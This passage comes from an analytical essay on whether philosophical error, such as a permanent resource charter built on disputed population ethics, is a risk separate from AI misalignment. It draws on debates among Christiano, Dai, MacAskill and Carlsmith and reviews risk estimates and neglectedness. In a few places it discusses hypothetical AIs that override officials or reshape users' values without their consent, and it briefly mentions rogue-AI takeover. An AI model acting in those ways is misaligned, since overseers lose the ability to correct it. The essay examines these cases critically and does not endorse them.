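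MacAskill also proposes giving major laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

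An expiry date would help only if somebody could enforce it, since each settlement will be able to defend its share. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, give that AI power over police and military machines, and store copies of it in several places. It would also periodically reload the original AI to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the other's systems. Such a system could presumably also enforce a charter's expiry date.

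A temporary rule can also change who votes on its renewal. Suppose ten settlements of equal size adopt the proportional charter for twenty years. Five of them quadruple their populations to gain resources, and the other five don't grow. The five that grew will then have 80 percent of the voters, who will have a strong reason to keep the rule. The officials could avoid this by fixing each settlement's number of votes at the start, but then they would have to decide whether people born later should count, which is close to the question they were trying to postpone.

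### Competing without letting competition decide

A long reflection requires rivals to stop competing, including economically, since growth can also give one side an advantage. Christiano called this a tall order and proposed decoupling deliberation from competition instead. By deliberation he meant people working out what they want, learning from each other and settling disagreements. By competition he meant activities such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars. At present, competing for years changes people's values, but with aligned AI they might not have to compete themselves.

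1. Each side tells its AIs to protect it and to acquire and keep resources on its behalf.
2. The people on each side use this protection to deliberate at their own pace.
3. When they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the resources.

If the AIs are competent enough, the people's conclusions will hardly depend on the contest between the AIs. The plan requires alignment, because misaligned AIs would compete with the people they were supposed to protect.

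For the charter, decoupling would mean dividing control over resources now and deciding later how to use them. Christiano discussed a very similar idea called secure space rights, a binding commitment to respect property, never to fight, and to divide the cosmos in a way everyone can accept. He found it hard to see how people could understand the situation well enough to agree directly on a good division. They might do better to agree on a process for reaching one that is flexible enough to handle surprises. The officials could then sign a charter that ruled out war but left headcount undecided.

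Decoupling works less well for persuasion, as Christiano acknowledged. People have to talk to each other to deliberate well, but talking also lets them manipulate each other. If the two sides deliberate apart, they can't learn from each other, and either may have turned hostile by the time they meet again. He didn't think intent alignment solved this. He also noticed that slow deliberation can prevent a bargain. Two powers that don't yet know which will be stronger both have reason to agree on fair treatment, but if they find out before they reach an agreement, the stronger one may no longer want one.

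Dai objected that people may reason well only because they have to compete. Modern standards of evidence and argument came out of the European Enlightenment, and in his account they spread largely because other societies were conquered, or adopted them to avoid conquest or keep up with their neighbours' living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people use their beliefs partly to show which group they belong to.

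Christiano agreed that competition provides a sanity check and that removing it was scary, but he saw little evidence that bad ideas would become permanent on a wide scale. Dai admitted he had no direct evidence either. He thought he saw severe backsliding in the politics around him, and asked why Christiano expected people to recover from it.

This disagreement may matter less for the charter than it seems. A society that is wrong about engineering does worse in competition with others, but being wrong about the value of modest lives wouldn't have that effect. If anything, competition would favour whichever theory produced the most soldiers and workers.

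Christiano thought the greater danger was that people would lock in a poor view before they had a chance to abandon it. He was inclined to support "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. A permanent charter would be an obvious candidate for such restrictions.

He was less sure how much time people would have. In his original proposal, he imagined at least ten years of deliberation and perhaps a generation, but when questioned he said this might not be realistic for biological humans. His best guess, in which he had little confidence, was that fast early agreements would protect people who wanted to deliberate slowly. People would have to get those agreements right quickly, with AI advice.

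### Whether reflection and bargaining would end well

*Better Futures*, the 2025 series to which both of these Forethought essays belong, also discusses what people would do with the time if institutions did secure it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the available value, and consider whether humanity would reach one of them.

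They doubt that nearly everyone would come to agree on the right values and act on them. People already agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, but the agreement may break down once everybody has plenty and must decide what to do with it. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, longer reflection could leave the officials further apart than they were at the start.

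Superintelligent advisers would correct factual and logical mistakes, but people would still differ in their starting intuitions and in how they want to reflect. Many people might also ignore advice that questioned their basic aims, just as politicians now choose advisers who share their outlook. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this difficulty arises whichever theory of morality is correct. If there is a moral truth, it may seem so alien to most people that they don't want to act on it. If there isn't, there would be no particular reason for people's reflections to converge.

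They are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary civilisation, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. An institution that allowed such trades might produce a good result without settling which side was right.

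Whether this would work for the charter depends on which theories the parties hold. If half of the resources went to each rule, the earlier figures would give 500 billion people whose lives score 2 and five billion whose lives score 90. The total would be 1.45 trillion points, compared with 2 trillion under the proportional rule alone, so supporters of the total view would get almost three-quarters of what they wanted. The average would be just under 3, compared with 90 under the guaranteed endowment alone. People who only want excellent lives for their own settlements might be satisfied, but people who care about the average across the universe would lose almost everything they wanted.

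Threats could also ruin a bargain. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small number of threats could cancel out most of the future's value. Bargaining also fails if a few people hold all the power, because the right view may then have nobody to represent it. It fails too if a majority can forbid whatever a minority values most.

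These are matters for institutions, so the essay partly supports the governance argument. But the bargain can serve the right values only if some of the bargainers hold them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that at least one person in a million, weighted by power, would reach those values and use most of their resources to promote them. They think a world where nobody aimed at what is best overall would be unlikely to come close to it by accident. Good bargaining rules therefore mean that fewer people have to get the philosophy right, but some still do.

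### The same argument applied to alignment

If every state agreed not to build advanced AI until researchers knew how to align it, misaligned AI would do no harm. The reasoning that makes philosophical error a governance problem would therefore make alignment a governance problem too. Yet hardly anyone concludes that alignment research is unnecessary, because the agreement would only give researchers time to do it. Likewise, a ban on permanent charters would give people time to work on population ethics, but it wouldn't settle which charter they should adopt.

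Dickens drew the same parallel when comparing the cases for a pause. The argument in both cases is that people don't know how to make a superintelligent AI safe, so they shouldn't build one until they do. Both also face the objections that a global pause is hard to achieve and that a partial one may be worse than none. One difference is that AI companies are trying to solve alignment but, according to Dickens, mostly ignore the problems that would come after it.

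The two delays also differ in what people would give up. Delaying the charter should be easier to accept because it leaves distant planets empty, while delaying advanced AI means people alive now do without the medicine and wealth it might bring. On the other hand, a pause for alignment could end when researchers had a method that passed their tests, but nobody knows how to tell when a reflection on population ethics has finished.

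A defender of the governance view could reply that alignment needs engineering as well as time, while the charter needs only time. That would be true if human philosophers could be relied on to finish the work and the design of their AI advisers made no difference to the result.

Dai's more practical objection is that coordination will probably fail. Forethought describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is tempted to speed up while the others wait. MacAskill sees some reasons for hope. Political leaders have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, and spies would probably discover a country that broke the agreement, so countries would be playing the game repeatedly and could punish cheating.

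One country or alliance with a large lead could slow down without anybody's permission. A participant in another online discussion similarly argued that competing AIs need answers quickly, because they have to know which resources are worth acquiring, while a project with a decisive lead can take its time to deliberate. But the government best able to wait would also be the one that nobody else could correct. MacAskill recognises this danger and prefers plans in which several companies or democratic countries share the power of the leading group, although each additional member with a say makes it harder to keep waiting.

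### Remedies in the design of AI

When Shah described value corruption as a matter of incentives, Dai answered that people could attack it "from both angles at once". One of the two technical approaches he named was to solve metaphilosophy, so that an AI could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The officials in version three could then ask it whether the case for the proportional charter was good or merely persuasive. Changing anyone's incentives would not help them, because the adviser who persuaded them was sincere.

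The other approach is a hybrid design that would repair the damage afterwards. The AI would use a model of idealised humans to work out what its users would have valued if nobody had corrupted them, and would try to restore those values once it was powerful enough. Shah suggested that people could develop both approaches later with the help of a corrigible AI. Dai replied that any corruption from before the AI adopted the hybrid design would probably remain.

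An AI that changes people's minds back is alarming because the officials might sincerely prefer their new views. It would also be misaligned on Christiano's definition if it acted without their consent. Still, the proposal shows that developers can influence the outcome in ways no legislature could.

MacAskill supports a milder version. He thinks AI advisers should push back when their users' aims are narrow, as a virtuous human would, and likens the difference to a president being surrounded by people of good character rather than yes-men. He would also like advisers to be uncertain about morality and to care about whatever is really good. He argues that an AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct the method, but one given slightly wrong values will tend to preserve them. But he doesn't expect companies to build such advisers, because companies will want predictable,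 uncontroversial products and an AI with its own moral aims may be harder to control.

MacAskill suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models on how well they help users form true beliefs and make good decisions. Its ratings might give companies a commercial reason to build better advisers. To rate moral advice, though, the agency would need to know what makes a moral argument good, so somebody would have to do part of the technical and philosophical work first.

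### Good institutions and good advisers

If governance were the whole remedy, ideal institutions should avoid the error even when their advisers are poor philosophers. A world government might spend a hundred years on the charter and consult everyone, while its advisers all assume that dividing by headcount is a technical detail. Some citizen would very likely question that assumption during the century, and the government could always protect itself by not signing anything permanent.

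A subtler mistake might survive a hundred years of consultation. If everyone relies on the same advisers and they all make the same persuasive error, the error could keep spreading during that time. The government could still refuse to sign, but refusing forever would also lose much of the good the future could contain. To do better, it would need good philosophers, human or artificial. Defining ideal institutions as those that always reach the right answer would not explain how they would avoid the error.

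Suppose the advisers are superb philosophers but the institutions are poor. An adviser tells the officials that the proportional charter rests on a mistake, and explains why. They sign it anyway because a rival government is about to launch its ships. They might also never ask the adviser, or replace it with one that agrees with them. As Dickens put it, solving philosophy is not the same as implementing the correct philosophy. Dickens gives the example of factory farming, which persists although, according to the post, nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong. An AI that overrode the officials would avoid this failure, but it would then be the disobedient adviser of version four.

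| | Advisers who are poor philosophers | Advisers who are good philosophers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Good institutions** | The officials can wait and may catch crude errors, but might adopt a subtle one that everyone shares | The officials hear the problem explained and have time to act on it |
| **Poor institutions** | The officials sign a charter that nobody has examined | The officials may hear a correct warning and sign anyway |

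Governance is therefore part of the remedy, and almost a precondition for the rest. Philosophical skill is of little use to officials who can't wait or won't listen, though a good adviser could sometimes prevent a disaster just by pointing out what badly organised officials had missed.

Governance also depends on philosophy. Dai once wrote that if people knew how to make and enforce agreements against manipulation, and how to get good standards of reasoning widely adopted, they might not need to solve metaphilosophy in the technical sense. Dai concedes a lot to the governance view here. But people can't enforce an agreement against manipulation until they can say what counts as manipulation, which is one of the philosophical problems they hoped institutions would give them time to solve.

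## How large and how neglected the risk is

If philosophical error needs its own remedy, people still have to decide how much effort to put into it. Writers on this topic often conflate three claims, none of which follows from the others: that the risk is distinct from misalignment, that it is large, and that too few people work on it.

Christiano once thought the risk was distinct from misalignment but doubted that it was large. In an early exchange with Dai, he said he tentatively expected philosophical error to do only modest harm over the next "subjective century". He was much more confident that people should treat metaphilosophy and AI control, as he then called alignment, as separate problems. Dai has at times held nearly the reverse view. He wanted "alignment" to cover philosophical error and thought the danger was very large. Whether the risk is neglected is a separate question,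 since a problem can be neglected without being harmful. If every AI company hired a hundred moral philosophers tomorrow, the risk would no longer be neglected, but it would be just as distinct and, until they made progress, about as large.

### What the estimates measure

A subjective century is a hundred years of experience for whoever is doing the thinking. If AI systems think a hundred times as fast as people, it could pass in one calendar year. Christiano's estimate therefore covers a period that may be short, and leaves out anything that goes wrong later. He was arguing against an older view that people had to settle a wide range of philosophical questions before building advanced AI, because building it would lock in the answers. He did expect poor philosophy to do some harm in the meantime, for example when people decide how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of speed,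 or how to bargain.

In the later exchange about the definition of alignment, Dai thought that the risk of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. He put both above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years. Christiano suggested that trying to influence how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than working on alignment. Dai then asked him to explain "only 2% loss" from the corruption of values, apparently taking a tenth of 20 percent. Christiano answered that the tenfold difference was an estimate of cost-effectiveness, "not for total value at risk", and did not endorse the 2 percent figure as a measure of the danger.

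A risk can be enormous even if research does little to reduce it. Christiano thought that most people don't care how their own values change, so understanding the process better might not help much. Dai argued instead that if users don't care, AI designers have more influence over what happens to users' values, and a small number of designers should be easier to persuade than everyone else. Christiano agreed that influence is more attractive where others care less, but warned that some of this work would be zero-sum.

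He also sketched how someone might argue for a high estimate. The changes of a single generation might halve the value of the future, and there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up people's understanding of how to prevent them. Those two guesses give an expected loss of 25 percent. The figure falls further with each of the argument's other conditions, which are that values are as fragile as it assumes and that better understanding is both achievable and useful.

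Estimates of the risk also depend on what AI is compared with. One participant in a related discussion thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they would not endorse. If so, AI would account for a smaller share of the total loss, but the total would be no smaller.

### Errors people can recover from

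Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on. His examples range from everyday doubts about whether a remark was dishonest to the political dispute over whether a fetus is a person. He expects AIs to make such mistakes too and to lead people into them, sometimes doing great harm. But he thinks a mistake threatens the whole future only if it sends people "more permanently, down the wrong path". He thinks rogue AIs are generally a much more serious problem, because a successful takeover is irrecoverable.

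This is a good reason not to count every philosophical error as a potential catastrophe, although lesser errors can still be terrible. Whichever view of the fetus's moral status is right, some countries have done serious harm by acting on the other one, though they can still change their laws.

Dai's remark that the world can probably recover from bad economic policies relies on a similar distinction. If a tariff makes food expensive, voters notice, and a later government can repeal it, because the voters still think hunger is bad. But people who have adopted the wrong values may be satisfied with the results. Dai imagined that, once technology allowed it, many people might lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. They would have little reason to include an expiry date, since a promise to reconsider in twenty years would make their loyalty less convincing.

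The important difference is whether the people who come to see the mistake will have the power to undo it, not whether the mistake is about economics or ethics. Nobody will be able to repeal the charter, even though it is an economic policy. Slaveholding societies had terrible values, but many later abandoned slavery.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough estimate of the risk needs three numbers:

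expected loss = *C* × *W* × *L*

*C* is the chance that people make a permanent choice that depends on a disputed philosophical question. *W* is the chance that they then choose wrongly, and *L* is the share of the future's value that a wrong choice would lose.

The charter gives some idea of *L*. If total wellbeing is what matters, the guaranteed endowment produces 900 billion points instead of 2 trillion, a loss of 55 percent. If the average matters, the proportional rule produces lives that score 2 instead of 90, a loss of about 98 percent. If the two theories are equally likely to be true and the officials choose by tossing a coin, they have a 50 percent chance of choosing wrongly, and the expected loss is about 38 percent. That figure assumes they make the choice permanent, so it still has to be multiplied by *C*.

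The numbers in the table are invented. They show how two people could reach estimates that differ by a factor of almost thirty while nearly agreeing about two of the three quantities.

| | Chance of a permanent choice (*C*) | Chance it is wrong (*W*) | Share of value lost (*L*) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who expects people to wait | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Someone who expects people to rush | 70% | 60% | 70% | about 29% |

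People in this debate seem to disagree most about *C*. Carlsmith would postpone the hardest questions until people have better AI, Shah expects a well-motivated AI to avoid irreversible actions, and Christiano denied that building AI would force people to settle everything at once. Dai expects competition and poor coordination to force the choice early. In 2025 he was puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of existential risk from AI still put it at around 10 percent while so many of these questions remained open. The philosopher who works full-time on AI safety replied that AI assistants would probably help with them, which is again mainly a reason to expect people can wait.

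The other two quantities are also in dispute. Anyone who expects AI to become an excellent philosopher will put *W* well below 40 percent. William_S, who thought a pretty good future might not need much philosophy, would presumably put *L* lower too. But nobody in these exchanges claims to know the answers, and few deny that a permanent mistake about what is valuable could lead to a great loss.

*C* also depends on the length of the period. If the chance of a permanent choice of this kind is 0.1 percent a year, it is about 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. If *W* is 50 percent and *L* is 60 percent, the expected loss is about 3 percent over the century and 19 percent over the thousand years. Christiano's "modest" loss is therefore compatible with a large eventual one. But the yearly chance would probably not stay constant. It might fall as people learned more,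 or be highest in the first decades after advanced AI arrives, when states and companies are writing many of the rules.

The formula covers only one choice. If people faced ten independent choices, each with an expected loss of 3 percent of the remaining value, their total expected loss would be about 26 percent.

### Who works on it

Christiano and Dai came closer to agreeing on how neglected the risk was than on how large it was. When they discussed alignment, Dai counted perhaps 20 full-time researchers who worked mainly on the motivation of AI systems and, as far as he knew, none who worked on the corruption of values. He suggested that a risk ten times larger than another should have about ten times as many people working on it, so even someone who thought the corruption of values was a tenth as important should want at least two people to study it. Christiano thought this was roughly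 right and was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

A smaller risk can be the better one to work on if it is more neglected. As a crude model, suppose the value of adding one researcher is the size of the risk divided by the number of researchers already working on it. If misalignment has a size of 20 and 20 researchers, while philosophical error has a size of 2 and one researcher, then adding a researcher is worth 1 for misalignment and 2 for philosophical error. But Christiano would also give more tractable risks two to ten times as many resources for their size. If alignment is more tractable by that margin, the advantage of working on philosophical error disappears or reverses.

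Those headcounts date from when the field was much smaller, and more recent evidence is mostly impressions. In 2025 Dai wrote that alignment teams at AI companies had virtually no professional philosophical oversight, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. He wondered whether the record of bioethics had put companies off, citing the ban on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID. The philosopher working on AI safety replied that at least a few philosophers at Anthropic worked on alignment.

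Both may be right, because a philosopher who works on alignment need not work on philosophical error. This one had seriously considered studying the questions on a list Dai published years earlier, but chose other work. Counting philosophers at AI companies, or job advertisements for them, would therefore overstate the attention this risk receives. An estimate based only on people who use Dai's name for the risk would be too low, since academic philosophers have written a great deal about decision theory, the ethics of infinite populations and the nature of normativity, all of which are on the list. Much of that work has no connection with AI. Newer efforts include *MoReBench*, though it was designed to test models, not to prevent permanent mistakes.

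### Problems that leaders cannot see

In November 2025 Dai suggested why neglect might make such problems more dangerous. His post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or commonly overlooked. His argument has four steps.

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, while they can see that a safety problem is unsolved.
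2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain open.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. So work on highly legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Suppose the officials refuse to use their adviser until it stops misquoting treaties, which engineers need five years to fix. A few philosophers studying the draft charter will take four years to notice that dividing by headcount is a moral choice, so they will notice a year before the officials sign. If more engineers join and fix the misquoting in two years, the officials will sign two years before anyone notices.

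When readers asked for real examples, Dai said that the problems legible to most AI companies include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants to exterminate humanity. He was reluctant to give illegible examples, because readers who could not see why a problem mattered would dismiss it instead of recognising it as an example. He later published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible, starting with philosophical ones such as decision theory, metaethics and metaphilosophy. His reluctance is understandable, but it makes the argument hard to test, since an important problem that nobody understands can look just like an unimportant one. One commenter suggested that legibility might correspond fairly well to importance, in which case Dai's advice would lead scarce researchers to do fruitless work.

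Several commenters doubted the first step. One pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a notorious failure of its chatbot, Grok. If leaders deploy AI despite known problems, solving a legible problem makes the AI safer without speeding up its deployment. Dai replied that the argument could be restricted to problems that would delay deployment. That answers the objection but makes the argument much narrower, especially since it may be hard to tell in advance which problems those are.

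Dai had the idea after wondering why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, when he had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. A commenter answered that a poor model specification, the document that sets out how the company's AI should behave, was extremely unlikely to slow Anthropic down. Without Carlsmith's work on it, they argued, dangerously capable AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse specification. This seems right, so the effect on timing has to be checked problem by problem.

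The same commenter thought the best time to work on a danger is probably just before AIs become dangerously capable, because the danger is then most legible and researchers can demonstrate it in experiments and try out solutions. Dai mentioned a related argument, that people sometimes have to solve legible problems to gain the skills for illegible ones. Both points are stronger for misalignment than for population ethics, where no experiment will show which charter is better.

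Another reader thought the disagreement was about what leaders will notice by the time it matters. Many safety researchers may expect the dangers to become obvious as AI grows more capable, and so think it most useful to have solutions ready. That expectation is reasonable for an AI that breaks into computers or ignores instructions, but less so for a sincere but mistaken AI adviser, because the officials it advises are pleased with its advice. Another worry in the comments was that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. For example, training models on human ratings can reward bad arguments that sound good.

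Dai agreed with one commenter that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise such problems exist. That point would be easier to explain than metaphilosophy. An official who knew only that experts had probably missed something would have a reason not to sign a permanent charter.

### Whether the work should wait

Perhaps few people work on these questions simply because progress is so hard. The philosopher who chose other work called them very intractable. To understand any one of them, a researcher has to read and think hard about at least ten papers, and then probably write a book that few people will read. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics and convinced very few of his colleagues. In population ethics and decision theory, proofs even show that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication. For example, a theory that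 doesn't favor vast numbers of barely worthwhile lives implies some other conclusion that many people find hard to believe.

Those proofs suggest that further research will not produce a charter that nobody can object to. Some answers may still be better than others, and somebody will have to decide which drawback is the least bad.

Another participant in that discussion thought the difficulty was a reason to slow AI down, whereas the philosopher preferred to wait for AI assistants. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* went further, arguing that many philosophical problems matter only once AI is extremely powerful, so human work on them achieves nothing and people should leave them to aligned superintelligences. The commenter expected companies to pay for solutions to any problem that stopped their AIs from being valuable.

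The case for waiting is strong if AI help arrives in time. Suppose a small group of philosophers would need 20 years to make some advance in population ethics, and AI assistants available in ten years could make the same advance in a month. If the group starts now, it will be halfway there when the assistants arrive, and will have saved them about two weeks of work. But if the officials sign the charter in the ninth year, they will have only the group's unfinished work to rely on. The incentive for companies doesn't solve this, because an adviser with a mistaken theory of population ethics could still be very profitable.

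Some tasks are also harder to postpone. Future assistants may be able to catch up on the literature in an afternoon, but they can't help with a decision if nobody thinks to ask them about it. The philosopher agreed with Dai that making these problems more legible is valuable, though mainly because people would then be more likely to put them to future AIs, and less because it would slow development. Work on training and testing AIs for philosophical skill can't be postponed until there are good AI philosophers either, since its purpose is to produce them. Carlsmith thinks people can already make real progress on it.

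Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining all the problems on his list to the right people, even with the greatest plausible effort. One source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand them. For the philosophical problems, that depends on whether the advisers are good at philosophy.
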